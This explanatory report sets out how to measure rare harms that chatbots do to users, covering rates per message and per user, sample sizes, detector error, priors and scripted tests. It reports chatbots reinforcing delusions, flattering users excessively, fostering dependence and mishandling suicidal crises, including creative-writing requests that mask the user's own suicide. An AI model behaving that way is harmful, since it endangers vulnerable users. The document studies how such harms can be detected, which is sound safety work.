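# Detecting rare harms to chatbot users before and after release to hundreds of millions of people

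## What is a rare harm to a chatbot user, and in what units is it counted?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. People use them for office work, homework and recipes, and some also talk to them about loneliness, fear or suicide. Usually this does no harm, but in a few cases the chatbot seems to have made things worse by agreeing with a delusion, mishandling a suicidal crisis, or taking the place of other people in someone's life. Such a harm is rare if it affects only a tiny share of users in a stated period, such as one in ten thousand a year. ChatGPT alone has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so a harm at that rate would affect more than 100,000 of them a year.

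Counting rare harms requires deciding what qualifies as one and whether to count per message, per conversation or per person. Each choice can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known public figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally raised mood and energy). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding percentages of messages are much smaller.

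| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a newsletter article from the same week, did the conversion at 800 million users. The column for one billion users assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025, but they may well have. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered the company's first report on teen use, released in October 2026. The October 2025 shares appear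 to be the latest that OpenAI has published for its whole user base.

The rows don't add up to a total, because some users show more than one kind of sign. The suicide figure for users covers explicit planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so dividing one by the other isn't meaningful.

Changing the definition of a category can change its count many times over. The medical information service epocrates described an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which 0.21% concerned mental health on a strict definition (an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem) and 4.90% on a loose one (any mental health content at all). The two counts differ 23-fold, though they cover the same conversations and come from the same classifier. Estimates vary by a similar factor across studies. In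 *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found reports that put the share of AI users who use it for mental health anywhere from 3% to 70%, and estimated the share at roughly 27%. OpenAI's categories are much narrower than "mental health", but their counts also depend on how each category is defined.

### Markers, failures, harms and excess risk

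ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed any of the people in that table. In public debate, people tend to conflate four quantities: markers, model failures, harms and excess risk.

A *marker* is something visible in a conversation that suggests the user may be at risk, such as a statement of suicidal intent. All the shares in the table are shares of markers, which can appear in conversations the chatbot handles perfectly and can be absent when a person is in serious trouble. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people who also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. About 25% of them scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms. The best model for predicting this from language missed half of that group, and only 34% of the people it picked out belonged there, compared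 with the 25% expected from picking at random. Spotting a plain statement of suicidal intent is surely easier than inferring depression from pronoun use, so OpenAI's markers are probably more accurate than this. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a condition from a chat log.

A *model failure* is a response that falls short of what the developer, or a panel of experts, thinks the model should do. OpenAI measured failures separately from the markers, and the size of the improvement it found depends heavily on the method. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut non-compliant responses in live traffic by 65%. On a set of more than 1,000 hard test conversations, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by almost 90%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found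 39% fewer undesired responses. These three results come from different baselines, conversations and graders. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

A *harm* is a bad outcome in the user's life, such as a hospital stay, a broken marriage or a suicide attempt. It may leave no trace in the conversation, since the user may stop writing. Many failures lead to no harm, because the user ignores the bad reply or calls a friend.

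*Excess risk* is the rate of a bad outcome among users minus the background rate, which is the rate at which the same people would have suffered it without the chatbot or without the new version. Background rates for these problems are high. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. At that rate, many people would write to ChatGPT about suicide even if every reply were faultless. Suppose that 1,000 of ten million users suffer some outcome in a year, and that 950 would have suffered it anyway. The excess is 50 people, or one user in 200,000.

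Excess risk is also a net figure. If a chatbot talks 100 people out of a crisis and pushes 150 others into one, the excess is again 50, though the chatbot has harmed 150 people. A low excess therefore doesn't show that nobody was harmed. The excess can even be negative for a product that has killed someone, so a list of tragic cases doesn't show that it is above zero.

A real case shows how much the four can differ. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her messages contained a marker, and a clinician could judge from the transcript whether the replies were failures. The harm is her death. Whether ChatGPT contributed to it depends on what she would have done without the chatbot, and one case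 cannot settle whether she would have told a person or nobody. The case does raise the possibility that a chatbot could do harm by being the place where someone confides, even if a panel would pass each of its replies.

The percentages of users and messages in OpenAI's post count markers, and the percentages for compliance and improvement count model failures. The post does not measure harm or excess risk.

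### A chain of three probabilities

These quantities fit together in a simple product. For one user over a stated period,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{risky situation}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{risky situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}).$$

The first factor is the chance that the user gets into a situation where a bad response could lead to harm. The second is the chance that the model gives a bad response in that situation, and the third is the chance that the bad response does lead to harm.

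OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning can serve as a rough weekly value for the first factor. If, for illustration, the model handles 5% of these situations badly and 1% of the bad cases end in harm, the product is 0.000075%, or about one user in 1.3 million each week. Among a billion users, that is 750 people a week, or about 39,000 a year if the weeks are independent.

Only the first of those numbers has a published estimate. For the second, OpenAI reported relative cuts in live traffic, such as 65%, but not the underlying rates. Its absolute rates come from tests, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models got wrong, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and simulated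 users (language models playing people in crisis). The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These results are strong evidence that the second number has fallen, but much weaker evidence of its level among real users, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases.

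The second factor also has to refer to the whole situation, not just one reply. A model that fails in 1% of replies has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a crisis conversation with thirty replies.

The product of these factors simplifies reality in some ways. It treats the risky situation as something the user brings to the conversation, which is reasonable for a person who was suicidal before opening the app. With delusions and emotional dependence, the model's earlier replies may have helped create the situation, so changing the model can change the first factor as well as the second. The third factor gives excess risk only if it is limited to harm that a better response would have prevented. If it includes any harm that happened afterwards, it also counts background cases, which would have occurred anyway. The product also omits harms that occur without any failure, such as the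 one that may have occurred in the Rottenberg case.

### From messages to users

Harm happens to people, but developers mostly grade messages and conversations, and the failure rate can depend heavily on which unit is counted. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations in a week, with ten chatbot replies in each, and eight replies in one conversation are failures. The failure rate is 0.08% of replies, 0.1% of conversations and 1% of users. If all ten of that person's conversations had eight failures, the rates per reply and per conversation would be ten times higher, but the rate per user would still be 1%.

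Converting between harm rates per message and per user requires a message count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in National Review, reports that 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user a week, or 1,340 a year.

If each message carries the same small probability $p$ of a failure, independently of all the others, then a user who sends $n$ messages meets at least one failure with probability

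$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $np$ is small. Consider a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages. A tester who looked at 10,000 responses would most likely never see it. Yet with 1,340 messages a year it would reach about one user in 150, which is between six and seven million people in a user base of one billion. To hold the yearly rate down to one user in 10,000, the model could fail only about once in 13 million messages.

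The number of messages per user also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. At that higher volume, a failure in one message per 200,000 would reach one user in 100 a year instead of one in 150, even if the model stayed the same.

### Why clustering breaks the conversion

OpenAI's figures show that the assumption of independence is false. If the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania were spread at random among users who send 26 messages a week, about 0.26% of users would send at least one such message a week. OpenAI estimated 0.07%. Users who show these signs therefore send three or four such messages a week on average, and the same calculation for emotional attachment gives about five. These inputs are rough, because the message count is from July, the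 shares are from October, and the figures are heavily rounded. But even if the true share of messages were only 0.005%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.01%, a random spread would still give 0.13% of users, nearly twice OpenAI's estimate.

Those are markers. A chatbot can mishandle a crisis only when a user is having one, so these failures are probably at least as concentrated as the markers.

Uneven use alone has little effect on the formula's accuracy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study of 981 people, the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, the lightest user about one minute and the heaviest almost 28. If every message were equally risky, heavy users would bear more of the risk, but the average risk across all users would stay close to $np$. The formula becomes less accurate when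 failures are concentrated in the same people.

The earlier rate of one failure in 200,000 messages comes to 4.7 million failures a year at the 2025 volume. If each failure affects a different person, they reach one user in 150. If each affected person gets fifty, perhaps in one long conversation that went wrong, they reach about 94,000 people, or one user in 7,500. The rate per message is the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only that rate can't tell how many people are affected.

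Fewer victims does not necessarily mean less harm, because someone who has received fifty bad replies is likely to be much worse off than someone who has received one. An average over all users also hides how often failures reach the people at risk. Suppose that one user in 10,000 meets a failure in a given week, and that all of these users belong to the 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning. The rate within that group is then one in 15.

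Clustering over time causes the same difficulty with periods, so a per-user rate means very little unless its period is stated. OpenAI's shares are weekly, and they can't be converted into yearly ones without knowing how often the same people come back. If the 0.15% were the same people every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If each week's 0.15% were a fresh random set of users, the yearly share would be about 7.5%. The true figure must lie somewhere in this fiftyfold range.

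### Sudden harms and harms that build up

Some harms can follow from a single reply. For example, a suicidal person might ask about a method, get usable instructions from the model, and act on them that night. It makes sense to grade individual messages for harms like this, because a reviewer can identify the reply that should have been different.

Delusions and emotional dependence mostly develop over many exchanges, and each reply may be defensible when read alone. It is polite for a chatbot to agree once that a coincidence is striking, but agreeing for the eightieth time with someone who has stopped sleeping may reinforce a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) notes that real conversations with chatbots often run to tens or hundreds of rounds, and that researchers have done little to study how they develop. Sehgal and colleagues similarly point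 out that when people disclose a lot and return month after month, any one exchange can look ordinary while the pattern is plain across the whole history.

Treating replies as independent gives absurd estimates for harms that build up over a conversation. Suppose a user comes to harm only after twenty reinforcing replies in a row, and the model gives such a reply 10% of the time. If the replies were independent, the chance of twenty in a row would be $10^{-20}$, and at 18 billion messages a week this would happen about once in a hundred million years. Long runs happen in practice because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement, and because users who want agreement keep asking for it.

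For harms that build up, the natural unit is a person followed over weeks or months. Following a person is slower and more expensive than examining a message, and the longer period makes it harder to tell which version of the model caused the harm. A version released three weeks ago cannot yet have produced a harm that takes two months to develop, and if the developer replaces the model halfway through those two months, a user who ends up in hospital will have talked to both versions.

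## How many people must be observed to detect a harm that affects one in ten thousand?

The simplest case is a harm that never occurs without the chatbot and that observers always recognise. Suppose it affects a share $p$ of users over some period, and a researcher picks $n$ users at random and follows them for that long. Each user escapes the harm with probability $1-p$, so all of them escape it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

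$$P(\text{at least one case}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a study of 10,000 users will find one case on average, but 37% of such studies will find none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, a researcher needs 29,956 users, about as many as in a large vaccine trial.

### What a clean result rules out

In practice the developer doesn't know $p$. It has followed $n$ users, found no harm, and wants to know how high the rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

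$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

| Users followed | Chance of finding a case, if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound if there are no cases | The same bound among a billion users |
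|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 30 per 10,000 | 3 million people |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3 per 10,000 | 300,000 people |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 per 10,000 | 100,000 people |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.3 per 10,000 | 30,000 people |

A study that finds no harm among 10,000 people is compatible with as many as 300,000 victims in a user base of a billion. To rule out more than 1,000 victims, the developer would need to observe three million users and find no cases. The upper bound on the rate of harm among $n$ people observed is $3/n$ with no cases, about $4.7/n$ with one, and about $6.3/n$ with two.

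The 95% means that bounds calculated this way lie above the true rate in at least 95% of studies. The probability that this particular chatbot's rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand.

Measuring a rate requires observing far more people than finding one case. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a study needs about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ cases. At one case per 10,000 users, that means following about 960,000 people.

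### Why a background rate makes detection so much harder

The reasoning so far assumes that each case can be attributed to the chatbot. When the outcome also occurs without the chatbot, a single case is weak evidence of harm from it. The researcher has to compare two groups, such as users of an old version and a new one, and test whether their rates differ by more than chance would explain.

Let $p_0$ be the background rate and $p_1$ the rate with the new version. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

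$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm when the versions don't differ, and $1-\beta$ is the statistical power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the $z$ values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

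Suppose that 15 users in 10,000 would suffer some outcome anyway, and that the new version raises this to 16. (OpenAI's weekly figure for signs of suicidal planning is also 15 per 10,000, but that is a count of markers.) Then

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.001498+0.001597)}{(0.0001)^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ million}.$$

The study needs 2.4 million people in each group, or almost five million in all, to detect the harm. If the harm had no background rate, 30,000 people would be enough.

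With 2.43 million people in each group, there would be about 3,640 cases with the old version and 3,890 with the new one, a difference of roughly 240. The standard deviation of that difference due to chance is about 87, so the expected difference is 2.8 standard deviations, which is what 80% power requires. With 30,000 people in each group, there would be 45 and 48 cases on average, and the standard deviation of the difference would be almost ten. The chance of a significant result would then be about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm.

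The next table keeps the excess at one person in 10,000 and varies only the background.

| Background rate per 10,000 | Rate with the new version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 78,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 |
| 15 | 16 | 2.4 million |
| 150 | 151 | 23 million |
| 1,260 | 1,261 | 173 million |

The first row is higher than 30,000 because one case isn't enough to show a difference between the groups. The last row uses 12.6%, the share of young American adults who had serious thoughts of suicide in a year. The two groups that row requires would together include far more people than there are Americans of that age.

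Researchers should not always count the rarest, most severe outcomes. A chatbot that adds one suicide attempt per 10,000 users probably adds more than one case of serious suicidal thoughts, and the size of the excess affects the number of people needed more than the background rate does, because the formula squares it. With a background of 15 per 10,000, halving the excess from 1 to 0.5 per 10,000 raises the requirement from 2.4 million to 9.6 million people per group.

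A study that finds no statistically significant increase in harm may still have missed an increase that would affect many people. Suppose a study has 100,000 users per group and finds 15 cases per 10,000 in both. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about −3.4 to +3.4 per 10,000. Among a billion users, the upper end is about 340,000 more people harmed, so the study would rule out only increases larger than that.

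One group of about 1.26 million people would be enough if the researcher knew the background rate exactly, but nobody knows it that precisely for chatbot users, who differ from the general population in age, health and other respects. Assuming a background rate of 16 per 10,000 when the true rate is 15, an error of 7%, would hide the whole excess, and the reverse mistake would show an excess where there is none.

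A larger sample doesn't fix the error that arises when users choose their own version. If people who choose the new version have a background rate of harm one in 10,000 higher than people who stay on the old one, a comparison of five million users will measure that difference more precisely but won't show whether the new version caused it. Random assignment deals with this problem, and a company with a billion users can assign five million of them by involving only about 0.5% of its users.

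### What an imperfect detector does to the count

Nobody can read the conversations of five million people, so a developer needs an automatic detector. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is a true case, for example someone whose delusion the chatbot has reinforced. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of other users unflagged (its specificity). That would be good performance for most classifiers.

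| Among one million users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged users, about 8%, are true cases. The detector flags about 11 in every 10,000 users, eleven times the true rate. It would need a specificity of about 99.991% for half of its flags to be correct.

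The more serious difficulty is that small changes in specificity look like large changes in harm. If specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.89%, the detector wrongly flags another 100 people per million, as many as there are true cases. This could easily happen when a developer releases a new model. The model might use warmer language, for example, and a detector trained on the old model's conversations might mislabel some of it as dependence. The developer could then mistake the extra flags for a doubling of the harm.

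There is a standard correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. If $q$ is the share of users flagged, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the estimated true share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

The numerator subtracts the false positives, and the denominator adjusts for the cases the detector misses. In the example, $q$ is 0.00109, so the corrected rate is $(0.00109-0.001)/0.899$, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

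The formula works so well here because we know the exact specificity in this example. Suppose the developer believes that the specificity is 99.9%. If it is actually 99.89%, the formula gives 2.1 cases per 10,000. If it is 99.91%, the formula gives −0.1 per 10,000, an impossible result. The developer can report a negative estimate as zero, but the estimate is still uninformative.

Measuring specificity accurately enough requires a large study. Reviewers would have to check about 384,000 people who are not cases to know it to within 0.01 percentage points, and that uncertainty would still be as large as the signal. Reducing it to a fifth of the signal would take 25 times as many people, or almost ten million. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between languages, age groups and model versions, so a value from one test set may not hold for live traffic.

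False positives add noise even when the detector's error rates are known. Estimating a rate of one in 10,000 to within 20% would take about 13 million users with this detector, compared with 960,000 with a perfect one. When two versions are compared, false positives act much like a background rate, so detecting a harm with no actual background rate would take about two million users per group instead of 78,000. This assumes the detector makes the same errors on both versions.

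Human reviewers can read the conversations of the 1,090 flagged users and discard most of the false positives, but this won't find the ten cases the detector missed. Those ten are among 998,910 unflagged users, and a reviewer sampling at random would have to check about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one. Review also assumes that reviewers can recognise a case, and the clinicians in OpenAI's evaluation often disagreed even about single responses.

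### Many observations of the same people

Conversations with the same person resemble one another, so a user's thirtieth conversation usually adds less information than the first. A developer with 30,000 clean conversations may therefore fall well short of the requirement if they come from 1,000 users with thirty conversations each.

Statisticians describe this with the design effect,

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

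where $m$ is the number of observations per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations of the same person. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by $D$. With thirty conversations each and a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 15.5, so the 30,000 conversations carry about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they carry as much as 1,000.

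If every user runs the same small risk each week, independently of earlier weeks, then following 577 people for a year gives about as much information as following 30,000 people for one week, because both come to about 30,000 person-weeks. But if only one person in 10,000 is vulnerable to the harm, a study of 577 people has a 94% chance of including nobody who could suffer it, however long the study lasts.

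For harms that build up over months, the researcher needs both the large number of people and the long period.

### Many outcomes and small subgroups

A developer also doesn't know in advance which harm to look for, so it may check for psychosis, mania, self-harm, eating disorders, dependence, insomnia and a dozen other problems. If the new version is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty independent tests at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

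The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the twenty tests then has to meet a level of 0.25%, and the sample needed to tell 15 from 16 per 10,000 in the example rises from 2.4 to 4.6 million people per group. A developer that keeps the original sample size will miss more real harms. A reasonable compromise is to name a few outcomes before the study starts, hold those to a proper statistical standard, and treat anything else that turns up as a reason for another study. A harm nobody thought of will then take longer to establish.

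Subgroups can make detection easier or harder, depending on whether the researcher can identify them. Suppose the whole excess of one in 10,000 falls on 1% of users, perhaps people with a history of psychosis. Within that subgroup the excess is one in 100. If the subgroup's background rate is ten times the average, or 150 per 10,000, the excess raises it to 250 per 10,000. Detecting that increase takes only about 3,100 members of the subgroup in each arm, who could be found among 310,000 users per arm, far fewer than 2.4 million.

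To do this, the researcher has to know who belongs to the subgroup, and chatbot companies mostly don't have their users' medical histories. Searching dozens of subgroups after the fact also brings back the problem of multiple tests. Testing ten outcomes in each of a hundred subgroups means a thousand tests, and about fifty would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

A worse problem arises if the study leaves out the people at risk. If one user in 1,000 is vulnerable and the chatbot harms a tenth of them, a random sample of 30,000 would include about thirty vulnerable users and three cases. But a study that excludes people with a psychiatric history for ethical reasons may well find no cases. The rule of three would then give a correct bound only for people like those in the study.

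An overall average can also completely hide a harm to a subgroup. If a new version harms one in 100 of the vulnerable 1% but prevents the same outcome in one in 10,000 of everyone else, the two effects almost cancel. No sample size would reveal this harm in the overall rate.

### Earlier results from aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same limits in testing flight-control software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ to these programs. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which implies about ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, one test computer would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 computers would run for 114 years on average before one of them failed.

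Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around this, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority output is used. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers can't establish that independence without observing joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they hoped to avoid measuring. When other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. A chatbot developer who multiplied the model's failure rate by a safety filter's miss rate would also be wrongly assuming independence, since an unusual conversation may well cause both to fail.

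In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. To show with 80% power that it is 20% better, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. The 11-billion-mile figure treats the human rate as a known constant, and Kalra and Paddock note that a proper comparison of two groups would require more miles.

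Waymo has now driven nearly the smaller distance, but by running a service rather than by testing before release. Waymo (2026) reports 270 million autonomous miles, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse (55 fewer). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes but only about three serious ones. Crashes of any kind are common enough that an independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found a lower crash rate after only about 50 million miles. Kalra and Paddock were right that the rarest outcomes take the longest to measure, but large improvements in more common ones were detectable much sooner than their 20% example might suggest.

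One way chatbots are easier to test than aircraft software is that a developer can run millions of test conversations in parallel. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can measure very low failure rates if a system receives inputs slowly in normal use and can process them much faster in a test. For model failures, the number of trials is therefore less of an obstacle than grading the replies and choosing realistic prompts. For some narrow questions about a model's outputs, other methods need fewer samples. But testers can't speed up harms that develop in the user over time, such as dependence that takes two months to form.

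### What prior evidence can add

All these calculations ignore what the developer knows before the study, which usually includes test results, data on earlier versions, and some understanding of how the harm comes about. With Bayesian statistics, the developer can use this evidence to assign a probability to each possible rate of harm, then update those probabilities with the study's results.

The difficulty is how much work the prior has to do when the target is very low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what an observer learns from a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. If the observer starts from a form of complete ignorance, the probability that the program survives a further time $t$ is

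$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. In one example, an observer concluded after 1,000 hours without failure that the program had an even chance of lasting a million, but only because the observer had put that chance at 46% before the test. The test raised it by just four percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to conversations without observed harm.

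A good record with earlier versions is limited evidence that the next one will meet its safety target. Suppose a developer has released eight versions and all of them met the target. If we knew nothing beforehand about how often the developer's methods succeed, Littlewood and Strigini's formula $(n+1)/(n+2)$ gives only a 90% chance that the ninth will meet it too. This assumes that the ninth version resembles the other eight, which may not hold if it has a new training method or memory feature, or if users behave differently.

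A neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem either. As *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out, priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when no cases have been observed. After 10,000 users with no cases, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of one in 10,000. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives one in 20,000. Among a billion users, that is a difference of 50,000 expected cases, and it comes entirely from a choice of prior that most readers of a safety report would not notice.

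The same work recommends using the available information candidly over deliberately pessimistic assumptions, because upper bounds can lead to bad decisions later. If no harm has been observed among 100,000 users of an old version and 1,000 users of a new one, the rule of three gives upper bounds of 0.3 and 30 per 10,000. The new version then looks a hundred times worse only because fewer of its users have been observed. A developer who chose the version with the lower bound would keep the old one even with strong evidence that the new one was safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If the estimate for each of the three factors in the chain from risky situation to harm is three times too high, their product is 27 times too high.

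Upper bounds are still useful because a developer that chooses its own prior has an incentive to choose a favourable one. Publishing the bound, the prior and the estimate together would let outsiders judge how much of the conclusion comes from data.

An expert's doubt similarly limits how small a risk their judgment can support. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the view that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a harm affects no more than one user in 10,000, but can't say how common it would be if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, the harm would then affect everyone, so a given user's overall probability of harm is about 1%. The expert's doubt contributes about a hundred times as much to that figure as the claimed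 rate does.

Even a modest amount of testing helps reduce this sort of doubt. If the true rate were one in 100, a study of 1,000 users would have about a 0.004% chance of finding no cases, so finding none practically excludes that rate. If the rate were one in 1,000, the study would still find no cases 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is as low as one in 10,000 therefore requires a much larger study or strong prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not allow claims of a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, whatever its makers believed.

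## What can scripted tests and simulated users show before release?

Before release, a new model has no users to follow, but a developer can write or simulate conversations with people in suicidal crisis and count how often the model fails in them. Such tests also find failures faster than following random users, almost all of whom are asking about something else. The developer can then estimate how likely the model is to fail in a risky situation, which is the second factor in the chain from risky situation to harm. The first factor, how often the situation arises, has to come from data on how people use earlier models.

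### Testing the risky situation directly

Suppose a developer runs 500 crisis conversations with a new model and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in such conversations is at most about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If 0.15% of users get into this situation in a given week, and each of them has one such conversation, then the share of all users who meet a failure that week is at most

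$$0.0015 \times 0.006 = 0.000009,$$

or nine per million. To reach the same bound by following random users, the developer would need about 333,000 of them and no failures. Testing the situation directly cuts the number of observations by a factor of 667, which is one divided by the frequency of the situation. The rarer the situation, the more the developer saves.

Nine per million is still 9,000 people a week in a user base of a billion. Over a year, it could add up to about 470 users per million, or one in 2,100. Lowering the yearly bound to one in 10,000 would take about 2,300 clean conversations. A company that can run conversations in parallel could easily run that many.

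Scripted tests and simulated users are useful only if the developer knows which situations to test. Running more tests about suicide won't reveal that a model has started to reinforce delusions. In 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that a version of GPT-4o was excessively flattering, partly because none of them measured flattery.

The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Suppose one crisis conversation in twenty takes the form of fiction, with the user asking for help with a story about a character's suicide, and the model fails in 20% of these and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is then 1%. A representative set of 500 conversations would include about 25 of the fictional kind, and the chance of seeing no failures would be only 0.4%. But if the test's writers didn't think of fiction, none of the 500 conversations would show a failure, and the 0.6% bound would be wrong.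 Transluce found a similar problem in recent models, which remain willing to help with creative writing even when details suggest that it concerns the user's own suicide. It identified this behaviour only during its evaluation.

The frequency of the situation and the failure rate matter equally. OpenAI's 0.15% covers only people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If an equal number of people are in a similar crisis but don't say so plainly, the bound doubles to 18 per million. If instead each of the original 0.15% has three crisis conversations in the week, the bound rises to about 27 per million.

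Making the test harder than real life gives partial protection. If a model handles 500 conversations that are all harder than anything users bring, it will fail in less than 0.6% of the real ones too. But when a model fails a hard test, its score is little help in estimating how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's published tests are hard in this sense, and its models fail some of them.

### OpenAI's scripted tests

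For its October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal responses, rated different models' responses and advised on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in each of three areas, had outside experts review its definitions, and tested models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area. It also estimated how often the models fell short in live traffic, and asked clinicians to compare more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones.

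| Area | Test failures, August model | Test failures, October model | Reduction in the test | Reduction in live traffic | Reduction from GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% | 42% (507 responses) |

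OpenAI's headline claim that inadequate responses fell by 65% to 80% matches the column for live traffic. The test and live traffic show similar improvements for suicide and self-harm, but the test shows a much larger improvement than live traffic in the other two areas.

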